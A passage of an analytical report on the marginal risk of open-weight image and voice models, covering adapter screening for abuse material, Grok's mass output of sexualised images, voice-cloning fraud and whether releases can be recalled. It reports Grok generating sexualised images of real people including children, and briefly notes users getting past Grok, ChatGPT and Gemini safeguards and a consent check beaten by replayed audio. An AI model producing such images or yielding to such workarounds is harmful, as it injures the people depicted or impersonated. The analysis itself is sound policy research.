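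Hugging Face can't see what people do with a model they download and run at home. But it also hosts apps, called Spaces, which can run on computers it supplies. When they do, the company is in much the same position as the operator of a closed service, so the usual objection that nobody can monitor an open model doesn't apply.

### Screening models without making images

A hub that wanted to check uploaded adapters would face a legal problem. The obvious way to test an adapter is to generate images with it, but in the United States and elsewhere even attempting to generate CSAM is illegal. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, propose a way to test adapters without producing a picture. (Some of them work for Thorn, the child-safety nonprofit.)

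At each step of turning noise into a picture, an image model computes many intermediate numbers before it arrives at its next estimate. The screening software attaches the adapter to its base model, feeds in random noise without any written request, and records some of these intermediate numbers. It never converts the result into an image. It then averages the records:

Φ = (1/mT) × the sum of H(t, j) over all steps t and noise samples j

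Here H(t, j) is the list of numbers recorded at step t for noise sample j, T is the number of steps, and m is the number of noise samples, usually 512 or 1,024. Φ is a fingerprint of how the adapter changes the model's behaviour. A simple classifier trained on the fingerprints of adapters whose purpose is known then sorts new adapters by purpose.

Sexual adapters on Civitai tend to be larger than others, so a classifier that examines an adapter's weights directly can learn to rely on size. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this by rescaling the weights so that size no longer distinguished the two groups. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random sexual adapter above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. After rescaling, the weight-based method fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the fingerprint method rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

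With access through authorised organisations, they then tried the method on adapters that offenders had specialised for CSAM. It detected all of them, but there were only 18 for one base model, 34 for another and 74 for a third. A method that catches 85 percent of such adapters would find all 18 about one time in 20. The method wrongly flagged under 1 percent of the harmless adapters for two of the base models and about 4 percent for the other, Flux.

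At the scale of a hub, those error rates would produce many false alarms. Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters, of which ten are specialised for CSAM. If the method catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, the hub has about 1,010 adapters to review, and 99 percent of them are false alarms. At 4 percent, there would be about 4,000 false alarms. Reviewers couldn't check a flagged adapter by generating an image, so they would have to rely on its description, its example pictures and the uploader's history. The method could still save most of the work of checking all 100,000, but it isn't accurate enough to justify deleting models or reporting users automatically.

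It also detects only adapters trained directly on the forbidden material, not merged models or several adapters used together, so it is a poor fit for most NCII. An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a woman contains nothing sexual, and most of the celebrity adapters that Transformer examined were for use with separate pornographic image generators. A hub needs to know whether the person depicted by such an adapter agreed to it, and the file doesn't record that. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs require evidence of consent before they host a model of any real person.

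## Marginal risk: what open image models added to older tools and closed services

People made fake nudes before anyone released an open image model, and in January 2026 they made sexualised images in enormous numbers with a closed one. The total amount of abuse is therefore a poor measure of what open releases caused. Marginal risk is the part that a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm under the baseline

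The baseline is what would have happened otherwise. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about marginal risk if they have different baselines in mind.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer releases an open image model and 100 incidents of abuse follow. Without that model, there would have been 10 incidents if only Photoshop and other older tools were available, 30 if carefully run closed services were available as well, and 95 if people also had the open models that other developers released earlier.

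| Baseline | Incidents without the release | Incidents with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Older tools and closed services | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Older tools, closed services and earlier open models | 95 | 100 | 5 |

A critic of the release can truthfully cite the 90 incidents, and its developer can truthfully cite the 5. But if the earlier open models already exist, the 90 are the effect of modern image models as a group rather than of this one release. Most of them would have happened even if this developer had kept its model private.

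### Six steps and two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing risk and leave the choice of baseline to the assessor. They apply the steps to two cases: fake intimate images and the automated search for weaknesses in software.

| Step | Fake intimate images | Automated search for software weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals or groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures | Attackers, from lone hackers to state-backed teams, look for flaws to exploit |
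| 2. Existing risk without open models | Photoshop, face-swapping and undressing software already allowed this | Attackers already had automated search tools, some of them free |
| 3. Existing defences | Platforms can remove images, but the software had already spread widely | Defenders use several layers of protection, search their own software first and pay outsiders who report flaws |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Several documented incidents; once someone shares a fine-tuned model, non-experts can easily use it | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model |
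| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Hard, because the models run on a laptop or even a phone | Easier, because defenders can use language models too |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | People will go on misusing released models even if later ones are safer | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

They concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for fake intimate images, and that the marginal risk for automated vulnerability detection was low.

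The second verdict, from February 2024, is no longer current. It relied on the absence of known cases and on the models of that time, and Kapoor and colleagues said it assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attackers and defenders. (*Lessons that carry over to open-weight language models* covers what has changed since.) Part of their reasoning may well have held up better. They pointed out that defenders search for weaknesses too, so a company that monitors its closed model can't easily tell an attacker from a security researcher. Monitoring is more useful against fake nudes, because a request to undress the woman in a photograph is itself suspicious.

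The six steps don't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework doesn't weigh marginal risk against the benefits of openness or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Older tools

Photoshop can produce almost any fake, but using it well takes time and experience. The face-swapping software that spread from 2017 automated part of the work. According to Ding and colleagues, the early models still required a lot of technical expertise and produced inconsistent results. A face swap also needs an existing sexual picture or video to put the face on.

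Undressing software removed most of the skill needed to make fake nudes. DeepNude, an app from 2019, had over 95,000 active users. It worked only on women, because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. A Telegram bot followed in 2020, and people used it to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

Two years before Stable Diffusion, someone with no training could already make a fake nude of a private woman. The Telegram bot and DeepNude produced images of specific people from a photograph, while Stable Diffusion at first needed add-on tools to depict anyone who wasn't famous. This weakens Kapoor and colleagues' argument that open models pose considerable marginal risk because, unlike earlier tools for sexual imagery, they can be fine-tuned to show specific people.

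Open image models clearly widened the range of fakes people could make. DeepNude made one kind of change to one kind of picture, whereas a personalised diffusion model lets a user put the same person in any scene they can describe, as many times as they like. Kamachee and colleagues also describe the earlier generation of image models as unstable and limited, and say people could often easily tell their output from a photograph. Better realism probably helps blackmailers more than it adds to victims' humiliation, since Ding and colleagues stress that the crude fakes of the 2010s already did severe harm.

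It is much harder to say how many more victims there were. Kamachee and colleagues cite a report by the security company ActiveFence that online threads about making fake intimate images of private individuals increased fivefold between 2022 and 2023, about when the new models appeared. But ActiveFence counted threads rather than images, and some of the increase would presumably have happened anyway, because undressing tools had been spreading since 2017. To isolate the new models' effect, someone would have to project the earlier trend forward, and nobody seems to have good enough figures from before 2022 to do that.

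Much of the older face-swapping software was already open source, and Kamachee and colleagues say that its release by online communities partly drove the rise of fake nudes. Comparing Stable Diffusion with these older tools therefore shows what a more capable open release added to less capable ones.

### DALL·E 2, Grok and the range of closed services

In 2022 the obvious closed alternative to Stable Diffusion was DALL·E 2, whose safeguards seem to have held up fairly well against this kind of abuse. Compared with DALL·E 2, nearly all the abuse done with Stable Diffusion that older tools did not allow counts as harm added by the open release.

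Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, is a very different closed alternative. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

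There are two main estimates of how many were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures containing women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million images, were sexual.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then scaled the result up:

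12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 65%, and 65% of about 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and scaled these up to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Sampling error hardly affects the estimate of 3 million.

The definition matters much more. CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A bikini was enough, whether or not the person was real or had consented. So the 3 million is not a count of fake nudes or, strictly, of NCII. But both estimates leave out everything people made privately. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual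 images of children aged 11 to 13.

Even on the lower estimate, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so it would have passed the Telegram bot's 100,000 in about twelve hours. Conger and colleagues also compare Grok with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a video takes more work than a picture of someone in a bikini, but the difference in scale is still very large.

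Grok shows that large-scale abuse doesn't require open weights. Weak safeguards were enough once X had given a mass audience access to the tool and published its output automatically. Other closed systems had gaps too. Ding and colleagues cite a *WIRED* report that people had got ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that a closed release is intrinsically safer, and recommended examining the safeguards that the closed service actually has.

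It is less clear that Grok did more harm than open models. Grok's output surpassed anything outsiders have counted from open models, but nobody can count what people make on their own computers. The Grok episode, in 2026, also doesn't reduce the marginal risk of a model released in 2022, when the leading closed service was far more careful.

An open release can also look less harmful just because the closed services it is compared with are worse. If the closed services in the earlier example were as lax as Grok, there might have been 85 incidents without the open release instead of 30. The release would then have added 15 incidents instead of 70, even though the open model would be just as harmful as before.

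### What happened to Grok afterwards

The company that runs a closed service can change it for every user at once. On 8 January X let only paying users create images through Grok's account, and the number of images fell significantly. A week later X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Stability AI could not have imposed similar limits on every user of Stable Diffusion nine days after releasing it.

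These restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from users moving to places where outsiders couldn't count the images.

Governments could act against the service too. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within about three weeks. On 26 January the European Commission announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

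The most direct order came from an Amsterdam court in a lawsuit by Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that works against online abuse. xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). Offlimits responded with screenshots showing that Grok still made sexualised images from photographs of real people after xAI had supposedly tightened its safeguards.

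The court ruled on 26 March that the companies had not shown their measures to be effective (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). It prohibited them from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok for as long as users could still use it to do this. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, reads the order as a worldwide ban in practice because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives.

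None of this stopped the abuse completely. In June, *WIRED* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The same article reports that SpaceX, which had by then acquired xAI, put Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in its IPO filing.

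The lawsuits have continued. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. SpaceX replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that the offenders had worked hard to get around them. In July, xAI had sued a user it accused of making CSAM with Grok. It could hardly have done so if that person had run a model at home.

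The European investigation seems to have moved slowly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, was still waiting for its outcome on 3 December. The law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of CSAM on the platform as a "low risk item". An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in that same week of December. Vergnolle doubts whether new rules are the best answer when regulators have not yet vigorously enforced the existing ones.

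Grok's owners have faced bans, lawsuits and the threat of fines, but apparently nobody had fined them over these images by early December 2026. X's own restriction in January, which came after eight days and a worldwide outcry, most clearly reduced the number of public images. There is no later count of how much abuse continues in private.

The advantage of a closed service is that its operator can change it, though the operator may be slow to do so or may profit from leaving it alone. The operator can also monitor how the service is used, but may do this poorly. xAI reports suspected AI-generated CSAM to the American hotline NCMEC, but Harrison Dupré cites NCMEC's complaint that these reports almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90 percent of them useless.

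### The models behind nudification services

Commercial nudification sites are hard to place in this comparison because they look like closed services but may run open models. Images from a site that runs an open model are part of the harm that open releases made possible, so counting that site in the closed baseline underestimates what the open release added.

Kamachee and colleagues say that the open-model supply chain has enabled dozens of undressing apps. The claim is plausible for commercial reasons. A site that sells fake nudes needs a model that will make them, and a mainstream provider can cut the site off once it notices. An operator using an open model needs nobody's permission and can choose among thousands of derivatives that others have already specialised for sexual images. The projects and hosting companies that Wang and colleagues traced show that people do build services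 on such derivatives.

Still, this evidence is about the supply chain in general. There seems to be no published survey that identifies the model behind each major commercial service, and operators have little reason to reveal it. Some sites may run descendants of the undressing software from before 2022. Others may send requests to a closed model through its API, which Ding and colleagues list as another route to NCII. Many of these services, perhaps most, probably use open models, but any percentage would be a guess.

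If the guess is right, open releases matter even for abusers who have never downloaded a model. Part of the harm would also be easier to stop than the harm from a model on a home computer, since a commercial site has an operator, a payment account and a web address. Kapoor and colleagues similarly think it is not feasible to stop general image models from spreading, but that it is feasible and justified to act against models tailored for NCII.

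### What one more open model adds

Stable Diffusion and its derivatives are already available, so releasing a new image model that does nothing they can't do adds very little abuse. The release adds more if the new model is better at something abusers want, such as more convincing pictures, an easier way to copy a face, or video.

Later open releases have probably mattered most in video. Older open image models were no substitute for a good video model, so the first capable open video models had few existing tools to replace. The Internet Watch Foundation counted sharply more AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, which is consistent with this, but closed video models also improved over that period and may have contributed.

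Small increments can add up to a large total. Start with the 10 incidents that older tools would have caused, and suppose that 18 developers each release a slightly better open model, one after another. Each release adds 5 incidents:

10 + (18 × 5) = 100

Each of the 18 developers can truthfully say that their model added only 5 incidents to what already existed, but together the models have added 90. The baseline for the last model is 95 incidents because the 17 models released before it added 85 of them.

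The problem gets worse when models are interchangeable. Suppose two developers release equally capable open models on the same day, and 100 incidents follow. Had only one of them released a model, abusers would have used that one and there would still have been 100. Had neither done so, there would have been 30. Each release has a marginal risk of zero given the other, and yet the two together added 70. Considering each release separately would never reveal those 70 incidents. (*Irreversibility: what could not be recalled and what earlier choices changed* discusses the argument that restraint is therefore pointless.)

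### Which baseline for which decision

Any judgment of Stability AI's decision to release Stable Diffusion in August 2022 should compare the result with the older tools and closed services available then. The marginal risk was considerable, mainly because of the range of images the model made possible and the derivatives others built from it. Grok's output more than three years later is relevant only because it shows that some of the harm would eventually have come by another route.

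A developer choosing today between releasing open weights and running its own service should compare the open release with the service it would actually run. A company that would run its model as xAI ran Grok can't cite DALL·E 2 as its closed alternative, and Grok doesn't show that openness makes no difference for a company that would run a careful service.

A developer deciding whether to release another open model can best judge it by comparing it with the best open models that people can already download, capability by capability, because a low average can hide one new ability that matters a lot. A developer that has already decided to publish the weights still has to choose how much to filter the training data and which safeguards to build in. The baseline for those choices is the same model released without those measures.

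Lawmakers are in a different position because a rule applies to many releases at once. They should measure the combined effect of all the releases the rule would prevent against a world where none of them happens but models outside the rule's reach remain available. In the 18-developer example, a rule that covers every developer prevents 90 incidents, while a rule that covers only the last one prevents 5.

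## Voice cloning: a weaker case against open release

The evidence that open models have caused harm that closed ones would not have is much weaker for cloned voices than for fake nudes, though people who warn about open generative models often mention the two together. The best-known incident, a phone call imitating President Biden's voice, was made with a closed commercial service. In most fraud cases, nobody has publicly established which tool the criminals used.

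### How cloning works and how good open models are

A voice-cloning model imitates a speaker from a short recording, without further training. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the French company Mistral that needs as little as three seconds of speech. Software divides the recording into 12.5 frames a second and turns each frame into 37 numbers called tokens. One token mainly represents what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 represent how it sounds. The model takes these tokens and the text the user wants spoken, and generates new frames in the same voice. For each frame, it predicts the first token, then produces the other 36 from random noise in eight steps, much as an image model turns noise into a picture. A decoder then converts the tokens into sound. Three seconds of speech comes to about 1,400 tokens, which let the model reproduce a particular voice in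 roughly the way an adapter lets an image model reproduce a particular face.

In Mistral's own blind test, native speakers preferred Voxtral's clones 68.4 percent of the time to those of Flash v2.5, a closed model from the cloning company ElevenLabs, though Flash v2.5 was not ElevenLabs' newest model. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) reports a weaker result for another model, designed for live conversation. Listeners found ElevenLabs more natural by 57.2 percent to 24.4 percent, but the two scored almost the same on likeness to the speaker.

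These preferences are a poor guide to what would fool someone. In the Chroma study, listeners also preferred ElevenLabs' speech to the real recording in 46 of 50 comparisons, so they were evidently judging by something other than authenticity. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) similarly reports that listeners preferred ElevenLabs v4 to Cartesia, another closed service, on every aspect of quality, but thought Cartesia sounded more like the person.

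A fraudster mostly needs a cloned voice to sound like the person being impersonated, and a phone line hides many flaws. No one seems to have published a test of whether the newest open and closed models can fool people who know the speaker over an ordinary phone call. Both kinds of model are probably good enough by now to do so on a short call.

### Which tools criminals used

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an automated call that imitated Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, linked the recording to ElevenLabs' technology. Bloomberg then reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible.

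Investigators had unusual advantages in this case. Many people received the same message, recordings survived, and a closed company could search its own accounts. With an open model, there would have been no account to look up, so cases where investigators identify the tool will tend to involve closed services, whichever kind criminals prefer.

Most cases are more like the one American prosecutors announced in November 2026. The charges, which are unproven, accuse three men of impersonating chief executives and lawyers to steal about $129 million. The defendants used AI to copy executives' voices and sometimes their faces on calls, according to the indictment as described in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's announcement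 doesn't name the technology.

Larger collections of cases don't settle the question either. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) classifies the risks of synthetic voices using 569 incidents from public databases and 1,067 reports collected directly from people in the United States. It lists both open software, such as Coqui TTS and Tortoise-TTS, and commercial services, such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, as widely used, but that doesn't show which tools the offenders chose.

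### How closed services checked for consent

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of six commercial cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio and concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

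Those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked users to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar declaration, that they had a legal right to the voice. The other two had slightly stronger checks. Resemble AI required the user to record the voice live, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer, according to NBC News' *AI can steal your voice*. Descript required a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement, which someone could fake with a clone from one of the four services that barely checked.

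The products were also cheap. ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI $1 to create a custom clone, and the rest were free. Claburn reported in *The Register* that four of the companies required only a name and an email address to open an account.

The companies had had some warning. After the New Hampshire call, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to clone eight politicians' voices with six popular tools. It concluded that such tools were "wide-open to abuse in elections" (Michigan Public, 2024).

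The Consumer Reports test measured how easily someone could make a clone. It doesn't show how well the companies monitored accounts afterwards, and some of them may have tightened their checks since.

### What the fraud figures include

The FBI's newest annual figures, in its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), cover complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, the first year in which it reported AI-related fraud separately. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million.

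Most of that money has no clear connection with cloned voices. The table combines the AI-linked losses with IC3's totals for each type of crime. Several outlets, including iTnews in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, report the three smaller AI-linked amounts. The investment figure deserves less trust because it comes from Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles. The site's other figures do match those in the press.

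| Type of fraud | AI-linked losses, 2025 | All losses of this type | Possible role of a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | in some deepfake videos |
| Business email compromise | over $30 million | $3 billion | in calls that back up a fake email |
| Romance and confidence | over $19 million | $929 million | unclear; the FBI stresses AI-written profiles and chats |
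| Distress calls | over $5 million | not in IC3's top ten | central to the scam |

Distress calls, in which a scammer imitates a family member in an emergency, are the only category where the voice is the main tool. They account for about 0.6 percent of the $893 million. Even if cloned voices accounted for all the AI-linked business email and romance fraud as well, the total would be about $54 million, or 6 percent. Some of the investment fraud must also have involved synthetic speech, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

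The $5 million figure could be too high or too low. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) notes that impostors were telling grandparents that a grandchild was in trouble long before voice cloning. A frightened person can mistake a stranger for a relative on a bad line, then read about cloning and assume that the voice was cloned. Other victims don't mention AI because they never suspect it, and many never report the crime. The FBI can rarely check whether a voice was cloned, because few people record their calls.

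If prosecutors' allegations are right, the FBI's figure probably misses a large part of this kind of fraud. The scheme they described in November 2026 allegedly took $129 million between 2024 and 2026, more than four times the AI-linked business email losses for all of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and at least one victim was a British company.

### Where voice fraud differs from fake nudes

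Copying a person's voice is now about as easy as copying their appearance, since a few seconds of speech or one photograph is enough. But early image abuse often depended on fine-tuning, and therefore on open weights, whereas a voice model can copy a new speaker without fine-tuning. Companies with closed models sell voice cloning as an ordinary feature, so a fraudster has much less need for derivative models or the hubs that distribute them.

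Voice fraud is also harder for a company to recognise than a request to undress someone. A fraudster and a radio producer might both ask for a recording of "Mum, I've had an accident, please don't tell Dad". A filter on the text would catch little of this fraud, because the problem is that the speaker hasn't agreed to say the words. A closed service therefore has to rely on watching how accounts behave and on checking consent, and Consumer Reports found consent checks to be weak.

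Unlike a fake nude, a cloned voice is only one part of the crime. According to court documents, the defendants in the alleged $129 million scheme posed as a company's chief executive in emails to staff, asked for help with a confidential deal, followed up with a call, and sent an employee to a fake lawyer. One defendant had a handwritten script for playing the lawyer. The money went to accounts in nine countries before the group converted it into cryptocurrency.

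Most attempts probably failed. Prosecutors list six victims, who lost about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the unnamed victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid. The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands, so roughly 99 percent did not pay. This shows how much of the harm depended on what happened outside the model, but it isn't a failure rate for cloned voices, because many of the attempts may have ended before any call.

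Victims and banks can also interrupt the fraud. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) quotes an expert who recommends that families agree on a safe word. An employee who gets a call in the chief executive's voice can hang up and call the executive back on a known number. People depicted in fake nudes have no comparable way to stop the harm.

Some voice abuse resembles the image cases. Sharma and colleagues mention a school athletic director who used a voice clone to make a principal appear to have said racist things. That recording could ruin the principal's reputation without anyone sending money. Cloned sexual recordings of a real person are even closer to the image cases, and open models could matter as much for them as for images, because a careful closed service would refuse to make them. Treating all cloned audio as one category hides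 the difference between these cases and scams for money, almost as much as grouping voice with images does.

### How much open voice models add

The argument that open voice models add little to fraud is fairly strong. In early 2025, some closed services would already clone a stranger's voice for free. A fraudster who can recruit a money launderer and keep an accountant on the phone can also tick a box on a website to use one of these services, so free software saves them only a few dollars.

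Researchers had done little to test this. Kapoor and colleagues found that Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 analysis of voice-cloning scams identified the threat clearly but barely compared open release with closed models or other technology. By contrast, they judged that a 2023 study of AI-generated CSAM had addressed all six steps of their framework.

Critics of open release can reply that a closed service keeps records. ElevenLabs was able to suspend an account after the New Hampshire call, and investigators can ask a company for payment details or login history. This helps with mass calls, which somebody is likely to record. It helps less when nobody recorded a private call, or when the account holder gave a false name and a throwaway email address. A banned customer can also open another account if signing up is quick.

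Local use may matter more as fraud becomes automated. Voxtral can start speaking almost immediately, and Chroma was built to hold a conversation in real time. Closed services offer fast speech too, but they charge for it and can notice a customer who makes thousands of similar calls. A criminal running an open model has only the cost of the hardware and the calls, and no provider can cut off the model halfway through. Voxtral's licence forbids commercial use, which is unlikely to trouble a fraudster. (Microsoft did withdraw an open voice model; see *Irreversibility: what could not be recalled and what earlier choices changed*.)

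The best reply is that closed services could become harder to misuse. Consumer Reports wants companies to verify the speaker's consent by technical means, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. If regulators forced every major service to verify consent properly, fraudsters would have a much stronger reason to use open models. Open voice models add little risk partly because closed companies have been careless, and a developer who publishes weights now can't take them back if those companies improve.

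On present evidence, open voice models probably added little to the risk of fraud up to 2025. Their marginal risk in late 2026 is harder to judge, because the models are better and public evidence on the tools used hasn't kept up.

### What evidence would decide

The most direct evidence would come from criminals' computers. Police could record which voice software they find on seized machines, and prosecutors could name it in court papers. Even 50 such cases would be more informative than the $893 million total, though they would over-represent criminals who get caught.

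Banks and company call centres already record many calls, so researchers could take a sample of confirmed frauds and try to identify the model from the audio, as Pindrop did in New Hampshire. They would need to allow for mistakes, because Sharma and colleagues warn that many detection methods work poorly outside the laboratory. The FBI could also ask complainants whether the caller sounded like someone they knew and whether a recording exists.

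A useful test would be for all the large companies with closed services to introduce strict consent checks in the same month. If voice fraud then fell and stayed down, that would suggest criminals could not easily replace those services. If fraud stayed at the same level and more of the recordings were traced to open models, criminals would have switched to those models. But if fraud stayed at the same level because criminals went back to imitating voices themselves, neither open nor closed cloning had added much to it.

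## Irreversibility: what could not be recalled and what earlier choices changed

A developer who regrets an open release can't simply undo it. Other people have copies of the weights, some have built derivative models, images made with the model are circulating, and communities have formed around it. Some of these are harder to reverse than others. Hotlines get abusive images taken down every day, but no developer seems to have removed a popular open model from circulation.

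### Copies of the weights

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel, a Stanford researcher, reported that its training dataset, LAION-5B, contained links to CSAM. He recommended that models trained on the dataset "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

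Eight months later the model was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in a month. Software can download a model automatically, so this is not a count of people. AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum asked the companies involved why it was still available, and Runway removed it shortly afterwards (*Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?*, 2024). Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

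The model remained easy to get. Civitai still offered it, along with hundreds of derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Users also re-uploaded copies to Hugging Face. When the user aki0327 asked on the site's forum why the original page no longer worked, someone replied with a link to another page with the same content.

Runway's deletion of one page was a weak test of whether the model could be recalled, because the big hosting sites left the copies up. A joint effort by those sites would have made the model harder to find, but it would not have removed the copies on home computers.

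Microsoft acted much faster with VibeVoice, an open voice model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September, after it found people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The notice doesn't describe the misuse. In an earlier version, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could hardly have met that condition for copies it didn't control.

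Users saved copies of the model within eleven days. According to its description, one mirror, *vibevoice-models*, got its copy of the larger version from a user who uploaded it on 4 September, the day before Microsoft's notice. Users also backed up the code. The withdrawal was only partial, because Microsoft still offered the smaller version's weights in 2026, on a page that showed about 35,000 downloads.

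According to the mirror's description, the copies also keep two safeguards that Microsoft built in, an audible disclaimer and an inaudible watermark. Someone with the weights may be able to remove these, but the copies at least included them, whereas Microsoft could not affect the copies by later deleting the code.

### Derivative models

A complete fine-tuned model contains a slightly altered version of the original's weights, so it works even if the original disappears. An adapter needs its base model, but any surviving copy works. In 2026, Suriyakumar and colleagues still used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as one of the three base models for testing their screening method.

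A hub can delete a particular derivative, which may help if few people have downloaded it. But withdrawing the base model doesn't affect its derivatives, and the developer usually doesn't know who has them.

### Images in circulation

LAION-5B contains captions and links to pictures on the web, but not the pictures. LAION, the non-profit that made it, withdrew it on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organisations supplied hashes of known abuse images, and LAION compared these with hashes it had already stored for its dataset. It removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them.

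Thiel had found 1,008 live links. LAION therefore estimates that the other 1,228, or 55 percent of the total, were probably dead, because the organisations that identify such images usually get them taken down. Some of the links may have died simply because web content disappears over time. In autumn 2024, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues downloaded a related collection of about 50 million pictures of faces for *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), and only 34.3 million were still available.

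Images on the open web are easier to remove than model weights. The law requires hosts to take down abuse images, and hotlines employ people to find them, but neither is generally true of base models. Removing an image from the web doesn't delete private copies, though, and someone who still has the model can make new images.

Cleaning the dataset helped only with future models. LAION urged everyone who held the old version to switch to the new one or clean their copy, and provided a way to do so, but models already trained on the old data had no equivalent fix. Thiel praised the new version, but told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

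### Habits and communities

People who use a model for a long time collect adapters for it, learn what works with it and teach others. They also learn to expect that models may be withdrawn. Users saved copies of VibeVoice within days, and after Civitai banned models of real people, some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches, according to 404 Media.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available models have a lasting influence because they set what users expect and what others build on. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits this well. Almost two years after its release, it was still being downloaded 6 million times a month. Newer models had overtaken it by then, but it had the largest collection of add-ons.

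### Deciding before release

Since recall mostly fails, a developer's most important decisions are the ones it makes before publishing the weights. A developer that keeps a model private can still release it later, but it can't undo a release. When the risks are uncertain, that is a reason to wait, though waiting also delays the benefits of openness.

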